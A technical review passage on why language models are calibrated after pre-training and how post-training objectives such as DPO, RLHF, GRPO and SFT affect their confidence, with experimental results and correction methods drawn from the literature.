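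Experiments that change one part of the training and hold the rest fixed are more useful here. In one, Huang and colleagues trained the tuned Mistral-7B for ten epochs, once with standard DPO and once with a version that capped how far training could widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses. From the first epoch to the tenth, standard DPO lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 42.9% and raised ECE from 0.28 to 0.41. With the cap, accuracy stayed at 47.6% and ECE rose to 0.36. Ten epochs is far more than usual, and the cap only slowed the loss of calibration. But accuracy and calibration got worse together under the standard objective, and changing the objective helped both.

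The strong claim that gaining competence erodes calibration requires accuracy and overconfidence to rise together within one training run, and it requires that removing the overconfidence always lose some accuracy. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) sometimes raises both together. Comparing matched pairs, however many, can't test whether the overconfidence could be removed without losing accuracy.

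## The case that the training objective, not competence, does the damage

Pre-training rewards a language model for matching the frequencies in text, while most post-training rewards it for answers that a judge or a checking program approves. On one view, this change of objective damages calibration, and the gain in competence merely happens at the same time. If so, training for approval could make a model overconfident without making it better at its task, and a different objective could produce the same gain in accuracy while keeping the model calibrated.

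The case rests on two calculations, one showing why log loss produces calibration and the other showing how a reward undoes it. The case is weakest on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which sometimes damages calibration even though it uses the same log loss as pre-training.

### Why predicting text produces calibration

Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its favoured answer on each of a large set of two-option questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average log loss is 0.696. Lowering every 70% to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673 without the model learning any new facts. Because pre-training minimises log loss, it tends to correct this kind of miscalibration.

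Log loss is a proper scoring rule, but no real model reaches its optimum, so the argument has to rest on a weaker condition. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved that a predictor is close to calibrated if no simple, smooth adjustment of its predictions would reduce its loss by much. They also proved that any predictor close to calibrated nearly meets this condition. A model with little knowledge can therefore still be close to calibrated, as long as no such adjustment would improve it much.

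### From tokens to meanings

This explains calibration on option letters, where one token is the whole answer. It is less obvious why free-text answers should be calibrated, since pre-training scores tokens, not meanings. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple proposed an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*.

They begin with a function $B$ that sorts every possible response to a question $x$ into classes by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into the same class. The model's probability for class $k$ is the total probability of the responses in it:

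$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

The model's answer is the class with the largest total probability, and that probability, $c$, is its confidence. We can estimate $c$ by sampling many responses and finding the fraction that fall in that class, so it is a form of sample agreement. The model is calibrated when $c$ matches how often its answer is right.

They then define a family of corrections. Each one multiplies the probability of every response in the leading class by $e^{\tau(c)}$ and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The function $\tau$ can take any value between −1 and 1 at each level of confidence $c$, so one correction might lower all the 70% confidences and leave the rest unchanged. A model is locally loss-optimal if no correction in the family reduces its log loss.

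Their main theorem states that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if it is locally loss-optimal. To see why, apply a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of a correction, and let $Y$ be 1 when the leading class is right and 0 when it is wrong. The average loss $L$ then changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = \mathbb{E}\big[\tau(c)\,(c - Y)\big].$$

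If confidence exceeds accuracy at some level, a correction with negative $\tau$ at that level lowers the loss. If confidence matches accuracy at every level, the rate is zero for every correction. The loss curves upwards in $\varepsilon$, so a larger correction does not lower it either.

The theorem alone doesn't show that real base models are calibrated. That conclusion requires two further steps, and for each, Nakkiran and colleagues prove only something weaker.

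As one step in their argument, the researchers assume that pre-training finds these corrections whenever they are easy to learn. Earlier theory partly supports this by showing that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, minimising the loss over slightly larger networks leaves little to gain from those corrections.

The other step in the argument is that the corrections are easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make all Paris-type answers less likely, it has to change the probabilities of its first token, before any answer exists. A small circuit can provably compute the corrected token probabilities if it receives, at each point, the probability that the response will end up in the leading class. This proof shows that a model could represent the correction, but not that a model would learn it in training.

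If both steps hold, a base model should be calibrated wherever it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will divide among the classes, even if it doesn't know which class is right. The questions must also resemble its training text. The misconception questions in TruthfulQA probably don't, so miscalibration on them would not count against the theory.

### Three predictions and 650 tests

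The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated on ordinary questions. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, though it doesn't rule calibration out. It also predicts poor calibration when a model reasons step by step, because the model usually can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the steps.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used math problems from GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five worked examples. For each question, the researchers drew 50 responses, grouped them by meaning and compared the largest group's share of the responses with how often that group's answer was correct.

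Nearly all the base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

The closest test of the objective itself is a comparison of three Mistral models, in which the DPO model was worse calibrated than the base and SFT models, both trained with log loss. DPO also uses a log loss, but it trains the model to predict which of two responses a judge preferred. A model could fit this loss perfectly and give calibrated forecasts of the judges' choices, while its probability for an answer no longer matched how often that answer is true.

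This is only one line of models, and the DPO stage changed the data as well as the objective. Most of the other tuned models had been through several stages, so their results can't separate the effect of SFT from that of later stages. The paper's November 2025 abstract attributes the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning", while the ICLR 2026 version attributes it to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The broader wording fits the evidence better but the theory less well, since the theory gives no reason to expect a loss from SFT.

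### Reasoning breaks calibration without any post-training

Base models were badly underconfident when they reasoned step by step on the mathematics problems, even though their weights had not changed. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 responses.

When a base model answers directly, its responses vary because of uncertainty about the answer, and an answer given in 70% of responses is right about 70% of the time. But when it reasons first, its responses vary because different attempts contain different mistakes, and the right answer is still the most common one even if many attempts go wrong.

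In this case, greater competence does make calibration worse. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that reasoning helps because the model reaches an answer it could not have predicted at the start, which is also why their mechanism fails. But reasoning produces underconfidence, so it can't explain why tuned models are so often overconfident. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems.

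A more direct test of the mechanism used small add-on modules, trained to predict the distribution of a model's own final answers from a GSM8K question alone. It covered five Qwen2.5 base models and three response styles, 15 cases in all. Calibration tended to be poor where the prediction was poor. Most of the bad cases involved reasoning, so the correlation partly reflects the difference between reasoning and answering directly. A more informative case is the smallest model answering in full sentences, which also had poor predictions and poor calibration.

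### More accurate base models are not worse calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered directly. If competence itself eroded calibration, the most accurate of these models should have been the worst calibrated. Among overconfident tuned models, they found little correlation beyond what results from the limit that accuracy places on calibration error.

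This is strong evidence against the broadest form of the claim. A 72-billion-parameter model has far more knowledge than one with half a billion parameters, yet it is no worse calibrated. The finding is weaker evidence about competence gained in post-training, because the base models differ in size and pre-training data. It also covers only one readout, and studies of another, option-letter probabilities, have found that calibration improves with size.

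### What a reward does to the probabilities

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model has a known optimum. For a single prompt, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0,$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Solving for $\pi$ yields

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(y,x)/\beta\big).$$

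*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that the formula also covers DPO. The formula multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Now take a set of questions that the model cannot tell apart. Answer A is right on 70% of them and answer B on 30%, and the starting model gives A 70%, so it is calibrated. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Because the model has to treat all these questions alike, what matters is the average reward, which is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds on A become

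$$\frac{0.7\,e^{7}}{0.3\,e^{3}} \approx 127,$$

so A's probability rises to about 99%. It is still right only 70% of the time.

| Starting probability of A | After training | Accuracy of sampled answers | Accuracy of always choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 52% → 58% | 60% |
| 70% | 99% | 58% → 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 99.996% | 82% → 90% | 90% |

*In each row, A is right as often as the starting probability implies.*

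In the middle row, the accuracy of sampled answers rises by 12 points. The starting model could already have reached the same 70% accuracy by always choosing its most probable answer. The model has learned nothing about the questions, and its log loss on them has more than doubled, from 0.61 to 1.46.

This is pure sharpening. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) describes the formula as an update in which the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. Here the starting probability already reflected A's 70% success rate, so updating on the reward counts that rate twice. If the reward follows people's tastes instead of correctness, the same arithmetic turns a 70% majority taste into near-certainty, an effect known as preference collapse.

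Training preserves the order of the three probabilities, so a correction afterward could undo most of the damage. If the starting probability is $p$, training adds $(2p-1)/\beta$ to its log-odds. Dividing the new log-odds by about 5.7 lowers 92%, 99% and 99.996% to roughly 60%, 70% and 86%. The order is harder to recover from repeated sampling, because 50 samples at 99% will all agree about two thirds of the time, making the question look the same as one at 99.996%.

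The size of the effect depends on $\beta$, and 0.1 is only an illustration. Training also stops before it reaches the optimum. But many current RLVR recipes omit the penalty, so nothing in the objective limits the sharpening. The best policy in the example would then be to choose A every time, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows more generally that an optimum can put all its probability on a single chain of reasoning.

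### Earned and unearned certainty

Reinforcement learning can both sharpen a model and lead it to discover successful behaviour that it rarely shows. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two effects.

The formula pushes the model towards certainty both on questions it can resolve and on questions it can't. Suppose the model can work out the right answer to a question but starts by giving it a probability of only 30%. If the right answer earns a reward of 1, every wrong answer earns 0, and $\beta = 0.1$, that probability rises to 99.99%. This certainty is justified because the model can work out the answer. On questions it still can't resolve, the same push makes it overconfident. A single training run can therefore raise both accuracy and overconfidence without either causing the other.

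A small change to the objective shows that this result is avoidable, at least on paper. Matrenok and colleagues study rewards that pay out if at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. In the example, let $q$ be the probability of A and let the model try twice. The expected reward is

$$0.7\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] + 0.3\big[1-q^2\big] = 1 - \big[0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3\,q^2\big].$$

The last bracket is the expected Brier score, so the reward is highest at $q = 0.7$, and training doesn't push the calibrated model away from that value. The best $q$ is exactly calibrated only with two tries and two possible answers. With three tries and no penalty, it would be about 0.6, which is underconfident. But only the rule for assigning the reward differs between versions, while the grader, the questions and the model's knowledge stay the same.

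Researchers can also change the penalty. *CARE-RFT* (2026) replaces the usual penalty with one that limits how far any probability can rise above its starting value, and reports that this preserves the base model's calibration.

### Reward models that favour confident wording

The derivation assumes a reward for being right, but RLHF may also reward sounding sure. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on nearly 3,000 pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. They added a random confidence score to each response, either low (0 to 3 out of 10) or high (7 to 10), and checked which version scored higher.

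| Reward model | Better response wins, no confidence stated | High confidence wins, same better response | High confidence wins, same worse response | Worse response with high confidence beats better one with low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 97% | 87% | 59% |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 83% | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 75% | 60% | 59% | 36% |

The fourth column shows the bias, because even poor responses score higher when they come with high confidence. Scoring a good response higher for high confidence is reasonable. For ArmoRM, the added line increased how often the worse response scored higher from 8% to 59%. The bias is much weaker in the third model, a DPO-trained language model that also serves as a reward model.

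The effect on trained models is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF with the PPO algorithm worsened calibration compared with the SFT models it started from. Their 24 comparisons cover two models, six datasets and two prompting styles. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in 11 comparisons and fell in 13.

Accuracy rose in 21 of the 24 comparisons, so the change in ECE alone hides part of the change in confidence. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum rose in all 24 comparisons, but only by about 1 percentage point on average, because the SFT models already stated very high confidence.

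Ordinary PPO training rarely asks for a stated confidence, so the reward model has few chances to reward one. Another run kept the biased reward model but added requests for a confidence score to some of the training prompts. When Llama 3 answered questions directly after this training, accuracy plus ECE was at least 98.8% on every dataset, which means its stated confidence was almost always near 100%. AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52.

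They then repeated this run after retraining the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on poor ones. ECE fell in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 8 points, and average accuracy rose slightly. The prompts and the algorithm were the same, so the reward model's treatment of confidence accounts for much of the overconfidence. The stated confidences still did a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.66. The new reward lowered the model's overall confidence more than it taught the model which answers to doubt.

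### Reinforcement learning with a proper reward

If the objective is at fault, reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule as the reward should produce calibrated probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disturbing one gene in a biological experiment would strongly affect a given measure of gene activity. The model stated a probability between 1% and 99%, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome.

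ECE on new experiments was 0.04 with PPO and with RLOO, a simpler algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. With GRPO it was 0.29. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in every case, so the models were about equally competent at the task, and whether they were overconfident depended on the algorithm.

The cause was a step in GRPO that divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose the model's predictions for an experiment range from 80% to 95%. If the effect occurs, the log rewards range from −0.22 to −0.05. If it doesn't, they range from −1.6 to −3.0. The log score penalizes overconfidence through this much wider range, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the two ranges about the same size. Without the division, GRPO's ECE also fell to 0.04.

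In a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability, standard GRPO drove the predictions to the lowest or highest value available. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, shows that the distortion can also flatten a forecast or move probability between outcomes, so GRPO does not necessarily produce overconfidence.

These models forecast events rather than judging their own answers, and their log reward has little in common with the right-or-wrong reward of ordinary RLVR. Still, the experiment shows that reinforcement learning does not inherently damage calibration, and that a normalisation step can damage it without improving accuracy.

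### Supervised fine-tuning against GRPO

A comparison from Amazon appears to test the training objective directly. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, some by SFT on the correct answers and some by GRPO. For each of two tasks, commonsense questions and content moderation, they trained on 500 examples and also tested the models on a related held-out dataset.

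| Test set | Accuracy: start, SFT, GRPO | ECE: start, SFT, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75%, 76%, 80% | 0.23, 0.07, 0.19 |
| OpenBookQA (held out) | 86%, 87%, 91% | 0.12, 0.05, 0.08 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79%, 86%, 89% | 0.19, 0.04, 0.11 |
| XSTest (held out) | 80%, 83%, 85% | 0.19, 0.09, 0.15 |

*Averages over the three model sizes.*

GRPO improved accuracy more than SFT did, but SFT improved calibration more. GRPO also lowered ECE, but Yaldiz and colleagues note that this was only because accuracy rose while confidence stayed near 100%.

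The paper calls its starting models "base", but they appear to be the released Qwen3 chat models, which had already been through post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues use the same names for instruction-tuned models and different names for the pre-trained versions. The comparison therefore shows that SFT can correct a tuned model's overconfidence and that GRPO leaves it in place, but not that GRPO makes a calibrated base model overconfident.

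The two methods also produced different kinds of answer, with the SFT models giving a decision immediately and the GRPO models reasoning first. Confidence was the probability of the decision token, which, after reasoning, mostly repeats a conclusion already written out.

The researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that led to another answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases and still gave it a probability close to 1. Even before GRPO training, the decision token had a probability above 99% in between 95% and nearly 100% of sampled responses. Much of the measured gap between SFT and GRPO may therefore come from where in the response the researchers read the confidence. Measuring agreement among several chains of reasoning might have given a different result.

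Another result avoids this problem because both models in it reason before they answer. Adding a log loss on the decision token to GRPO, with a uniform distribution over the options as the target after wrong answers, reduced ECE below that of ordinary GRPO in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Average accuracy stayed about the same.

### When supervised fine-tuning miscalibrates

One objection is that SFT also minimises log loss and still often makes calibration worse, which should not happen if the loss function were all that mattered. Zhu and colleagues saw ECE rise with repeated passes over the same instructions. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) reports a significant loss of calibration after instruction tuning in a range of open models. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*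 (2026) finds a similar loss in every language tested, including languages that the tuning data probably did not contain.

But a proper loss favours calibration only on data like the training data. Pre-training covers an enormous range of text, so most test questions resemble something in it. An SFT dataset may consist of polished replies to a narrow set of requests, nearly all written by someone who knew the answer. A model that matches those replies well has learned how often confident statements are right in that dataset, but its own confident statements will be right less often.

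Training repeatedly on the same examples causes a separate problem. Each example has a single target, so a model that has memorised the example can lower its training loss by moving its confidence in that target towards 100%, while its loss on new questions rises. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why image classifiers are often overconfident and base language models are not. Developers stop pre-training before the loss on new text begins to rise, but they often keep training classifiers past that point because accuracy is still improving. Making several passes over a small SFT dataset carries the same risk.

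The effect of fine-tuning on calibration also depends on how much of the training data the model already knows. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions in OpenBookQA, a science quiz, by whether a model could already answer them. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on equal-sized sets that mixed known and unknown questions in six proportions. Calibration worsened as the share of known questions rose, both on OpenBookQA and on two other datasets.

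On known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept climbing. On unknown questions, the two rose together. After 600 steps, the model trained on known questions also had worse discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.85 for the one trained on unknown questions.

Selection probably explains much of this. If a training set contains only questions the model gets right, the calibrated confidence on that set is 100%. Log loss pushes the model towards that value, and the model then carries the same confidence over to questions it gets wrong.

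Wang and colleagues see a tension between knowledge and calibration, because the more a model learns in pre-training, the more of any later dataset it will already know. This is the best argument in the SFT literature that competence itself contributes to the problem. However, their experiments started from instruction-tuned models, so they don't show how a calibrated base model would respond. Accuracy also didn't depend on the harmful examples, since it improved when the researchers removed known questions from the training data. The effect on calibration was inconsistent. Removing a quarter of the known questions lowered ECE on ARC-Challenge, another science test, but raised it on OpenBookQA.

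## The case that a tuned model keeps its uncertainty but no longer shows it

Suppose a model's internal estimate gives answer A an 80% chance of being right and answer B a 20% chance. A base model will write A about 80% of the time, so its answer probabilities match its estimate. A helpful assistant should answer A every time, because that is right more often than choosing A and B in proportion to their chances. The assistant then gives A a probability near 100%. It will look overconfident if that number is read as its confidence that A is right, but the 80% estimate may still be there internally.

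On this view, a base model's answer probabilities reflect its internal estimates of how likely each answer is to be right, but after tuning they reflect which answer the model will give. The argument came up early, in online discussion of OpenAI's calibration chart for GPT-4, as a reply to people who thought the chart showed that RLHF had taught the model to exaggerate its confidence. If the argument is correct, always giving the best guess makes the model more accurate but also makes it look overconfident, without damaging its internal estimates.

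Part of the chart doesn't quite fit the idea that the tuned GPT-4 always gave its best guess. Such a model would have almost no answer probabilities in the middle of the range. This one still had some, and they were better calibrated between 10% and 40% than between 60% and 90%.

Training might stretch the answer probabilities towards 0% and 100% but keep their order, in which case a simple correction can restore them. Or it might push nearly all of them to 100%, and any surviving estimate of the model's uncertainty would have to come from elsewhere, such as its stated confidence or its activations. If the tuned model has kept its uncertainty, some measure of it should still separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as the base model's confidence did.

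### An estimate worth preserving

The argument assumes that base models have a usable estimate of their own uncertainty. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave the first broad evidence that they do in 2022. They tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and found that calibration on multiple-choice option letters improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

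Choosing an option letter only requires a model to compare the listed answers. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. They therefore asked about one answer at a time, using P(True). On answers taken from multiple-choice tests, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

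When the models judged their own answers without examples, P(True), the probability they gave to an answer being correct, mostly stayed close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration much more than AUROC, which suggests that the model could already partly tell its right answers from its wrong ones and mainly needed to learn what probabilities to assign. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size.

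The team also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right, and called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". After training on trivia alone, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.62 on grade-school word problems. The arithmetic result shows that a model can rank questions well by how likely it is to answer them correctly, even when the probabilities it gives are wrong. Training on arithmetic and other tasks as well cut the Brier score on arithmetic from 0.194 to 0.042, while AUROC rose only from 0.93 to 0.99.

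All of these results come from models without RLHF. Kadavath and colleagues also ran one quick experiment on an RLHF model built from the same base models. Its answer probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed them on three tests. With two options, that temperature turns 99% into 86% and 95% into 76%. Since the same temperature worked on all three, RLHF seems to have stretched the probabilities fairly evenly, much like the order-preserving shift that a simple reward produces in theory.

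This evidence was encouraging but limited. The researchers showed calibration curves for the RLHF model but no measure of discrimination, and they warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

### Asking the model for a number

If a tuned model's answers show only its best guess, researchers can still ask it how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried this on ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat. They compared the stated probabilities with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, because token probabilities were not available for most of these models. One version of the prompt asked for a single guess and its probability, while another asked for four guesses with a probability for each, of which the researchers used the one the model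 rated most probable.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ (science questions) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.08, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.22, 0.20, 0.06 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 |
| ChatGPT | 0.14, 0.07, 0.05 | 0.26, 0.23, 0.07 | 0.45, 0.39, 0.20 |
| Claude 2 | 0.09, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.18, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.41, 0.35, 0.27 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 0.15, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.27, 0.20, 0.11 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.23 |

*Each cell gives expected calibration error (ECE) for sample agreement, for one guess with a stated probability, and for four guesses with stated probabilities.*

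Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than sample agreement, especially when the model also had to name alternatives. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for alternatives from psychology, where considering the opposite view reduces people's overconfidence. Claude 1, an older model, benefited less. When it gave a single guess, its stated confidence had a slightly worse ECE than sample agreement on two of the three datasets.

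Better calibration could come simply from lower stated confidence. To check whether stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, Tian and colleagues measured a model's accuracy as it answers more questions, starting with those it is most confident about. The area under this curve depends on overall accuracy as well as on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When GPT-4 gave a single guess, switching from repeated sampling to stated confidence barely changed the area on TriviaQA (0.95 to 0.94) or SciQ (0.82 to 0.84), but raised it from 0.46 to 0.62 on TruthfulQA. GPT-4 also used much less confident wording on TruthfulQA than on ordinary factual questions. So on questions that invite popular misconceptions, its stated confidence seems to include some doubt that repeated sampling missed. For Llama 2, stated confidence was better calibrated on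 TriviaQA and SciQ but separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

Asking for four guesses mostly lowered stated confidence without better separating right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, ChatGPT's ECE halved, but its area under the curve fell from 0.55 with one guess to 0.46 with four.

Later results on open models are mixed. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same style of prompt on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probabilities in 13 of 15 comparisons. But in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that stated confidence was better on MMLU for only one of four models.

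### Why rating every option gives a different result

These findings seem to conflict with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results for six model pairs on MMLU. The percentages those models stated were much worse calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to the option letters, and tuning made the stated percentages even worse. Tian and colleagues, by contrast, had found stated confidence to be among the best measures of a tuned model's uncertainty.

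Much of the difference probably comes from which answers the models rated. Tian and colleagues scored only the answer the model proposed. In the MMLU test, models gave a confidence for each of the four options, three of which were wrong. For example, a model that always gives the right option 95% and each of the others 60% would rank the right answer first every time. Its ECE would be 0.05 on its own answers, but $(0.05 + 3 \times 0.60)/4 \approx 0.46$ across all four options.

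The tuned models in the MMLU test behaved somewhat like this. When the four options appeared as the models' own answers, the confidences added up to about 200% or more, an average of at least about 50% per option. Only 25% of the options were right, so ECE had to be about 0.25 or higher, however well the models ranked the options.

Tian and colleagues compared two measures of confidence in the same tuned model, while the MMLU test compared a base model with its tuned version on a single measure. A tuned model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than the agreement among its sampled answers and still be worse calibrated than its base model's stated confidence. The MMLU result still shows a real loss of calibration, because tuning made the models more willing to accept whatever answer they were shown.

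*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) hypothesizes that this happens because models are most suggestible about claims on which they have little information. In its experiments, models were more suggestible about claims on which they were less accurate. In the proposed correction, a model generates alternatives to its answer, rates its confidence in each one separately, and divides its confidence in the answer by the sum of all the ratings, including the answer's. An answer rated 80% with alternatives rated 70% and 50% is corrected to 40%, while an answer rated 90% with two alternatives rated 5% each stays at 90%. The full method also gives less weight to alternatives that overlap or don't contradict the answer, and takes into account how often sampled answers agree.

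A correction like this can work only if the model rates alternatives lower when its own answer is correct. The individual ratings may then be far too high while their relative sizes still indicate whether the answer is likely to be correct.

### Borrowing confidence from the base model

Several recent methods use a tuned model's base model to correct its confidence, without any labelled answers. The simplest version of *BaseCal* runs the question and the tuned model's answer through the base model, then uses the average probability the base model gives to the answer's tokens as the confidence.

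A second version avoids running the base model each time. It fits a linear map that turns the tuned model's final-layer activations into approximations of the base model's, then applies the base model's output layer to the result. Fitting the map requires questions but not their correct answers.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.11, 0.04, 0.03 |
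| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.34, 0.11, 0.14 | 0.56, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.26, 0.04, 0.09 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.21, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.44, 0.23, 0.27 | 0.25, 0.05, 0.05 |

*Each cell gives ECE for the tuned model's own token probabilities, for the base model's probabilities of the same answers, and for the linear map.*

Across five datasets, re-scoring with the base model cut average ECE by 56%, and the linear map cut it by 50%. Large calibration errors remained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Re-scoring worked better with larger models. On TriviaQA, ECE after re-scoring was 0.11 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.04 for the 72-billion-parameter version.

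Tan and colleagues also found that a temperature fitted to labelled answers from one dataset did not transfer well to others. For Llama 3.1 8B, using it on another dataset raised ECE by 0.09 on average, while the linear map did about as well on new datasets as on the data it was fitted to. The temperature result is less encouraging than the 2022 RLHF experiment, where one temperature worked for three tests.

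Luo and colleagues keep the tuned model's option probabilities and use the base model only to choose a temperature. They first picked the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's. This made the tuned model underconfident, because the two models favour different options on some questions. Suppose the base model gives the tuned model's top option only 10%. No temperature can lower the top option of four below 25%, so the closest match is the flattest possible distribution, and each such question pushes the chosen temperature up.

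Their solution, disagreement-aware alignment, fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same option. Average ECE across MMLU subjects fell from 0.24 to 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.13 to 0.08 for Llama 3 70B. A temperature fitted to a small set of labelled answers did slightly worse in both cases.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, looked at what happens inside the network on the questions this method leaves out. They used the logit lens to compare the option probabilities of the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B layer by layer. The probabilities mostly matched across layers when the two models chose the same answer, although the tuned model ended up more confident. They diverged sharply at an intermediate layer when the models chose different answers.

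We would expect the first pattern if post-training only inflated an existing estimate. The second is harder to reconcile with that view because post-training had changed how the model reached its answer, so the base model's estimate for a different answer is no longer very informative.

Their method, first called Dual-Align and later DiCal, uses both kinds of question. It matches the final probabilities and also how evenly each model's support for its answer is spread over the layers after the split. The result is again a single temperature. On MMLU, it reduced ECE from 0.11 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.17 to 0.02 for Qwen2.5 14B and from 0.24 to 0.05 for Gemma 3 27B. The best temperature fitted with labels reached 0.02, 0.02 and 0.05. Rescaling the logits can therefore remove most of these models' measured ECE on MMLU.

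### What the borrowed confidence proves about the tuned model

Re-scoring an answer with the base model shows that the base model can assess it, not that the tuned model still has its own estimate. The reference model need not even be related to the model it corrects. Disagreement-aware alignment used Google's base model Gemma 3 12B as the reference for OpenAI's GPT-4o and cut GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 0.21 to 0.07. Gemma can't contain an uncertainty estimate hidden inside GPT-4o, so it only indicated how confident a better-calibrated model would be on the questions where both chose the same option.

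However, the GPT-4o experiment does indicate that GPT-4o's own probabilities carried some information about which answers were right. After the temperature correction, its Brier score was 0.148. If GPT-4o was overconfident throughout, its accuracy was at most 79%, and giving every answer the same confidence would have scored at least 0.167, which is worse. The correction can't have added this information, because a temperature barely changes the order of the confidences.

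The *BaseCal* results allow a similar comparison. On TriviaQA, a temperature fitted with labels gave the tuned Llama model an ECE of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.170, while re-scoring the same answers with the base model gave 0.03 and 0.172. For Olmo 2, the Brier scores were 0.194 and 0.195. When two sets of confidences for the same answers are both nearly calibrated, similar Brier scores mean that they separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Re-scoring with the base model therefore corrected the scale of the confidences but added little information about which answers were right beyond what the tuned model's own probabilities contained.

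On MMLU, the base model seems to have helped more. Re-scoring gave the Llama model's answers a Brier score of 0.147, compared with 0.180 for disagreement-aware alignment, although both had low ECE. The other two models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. This would mean that the tuned models' output probabilities had become somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, unless the gaps arise because the two methods compute probabilities differently, one by averaging over the answer's tokens and the other by comparing option letters.

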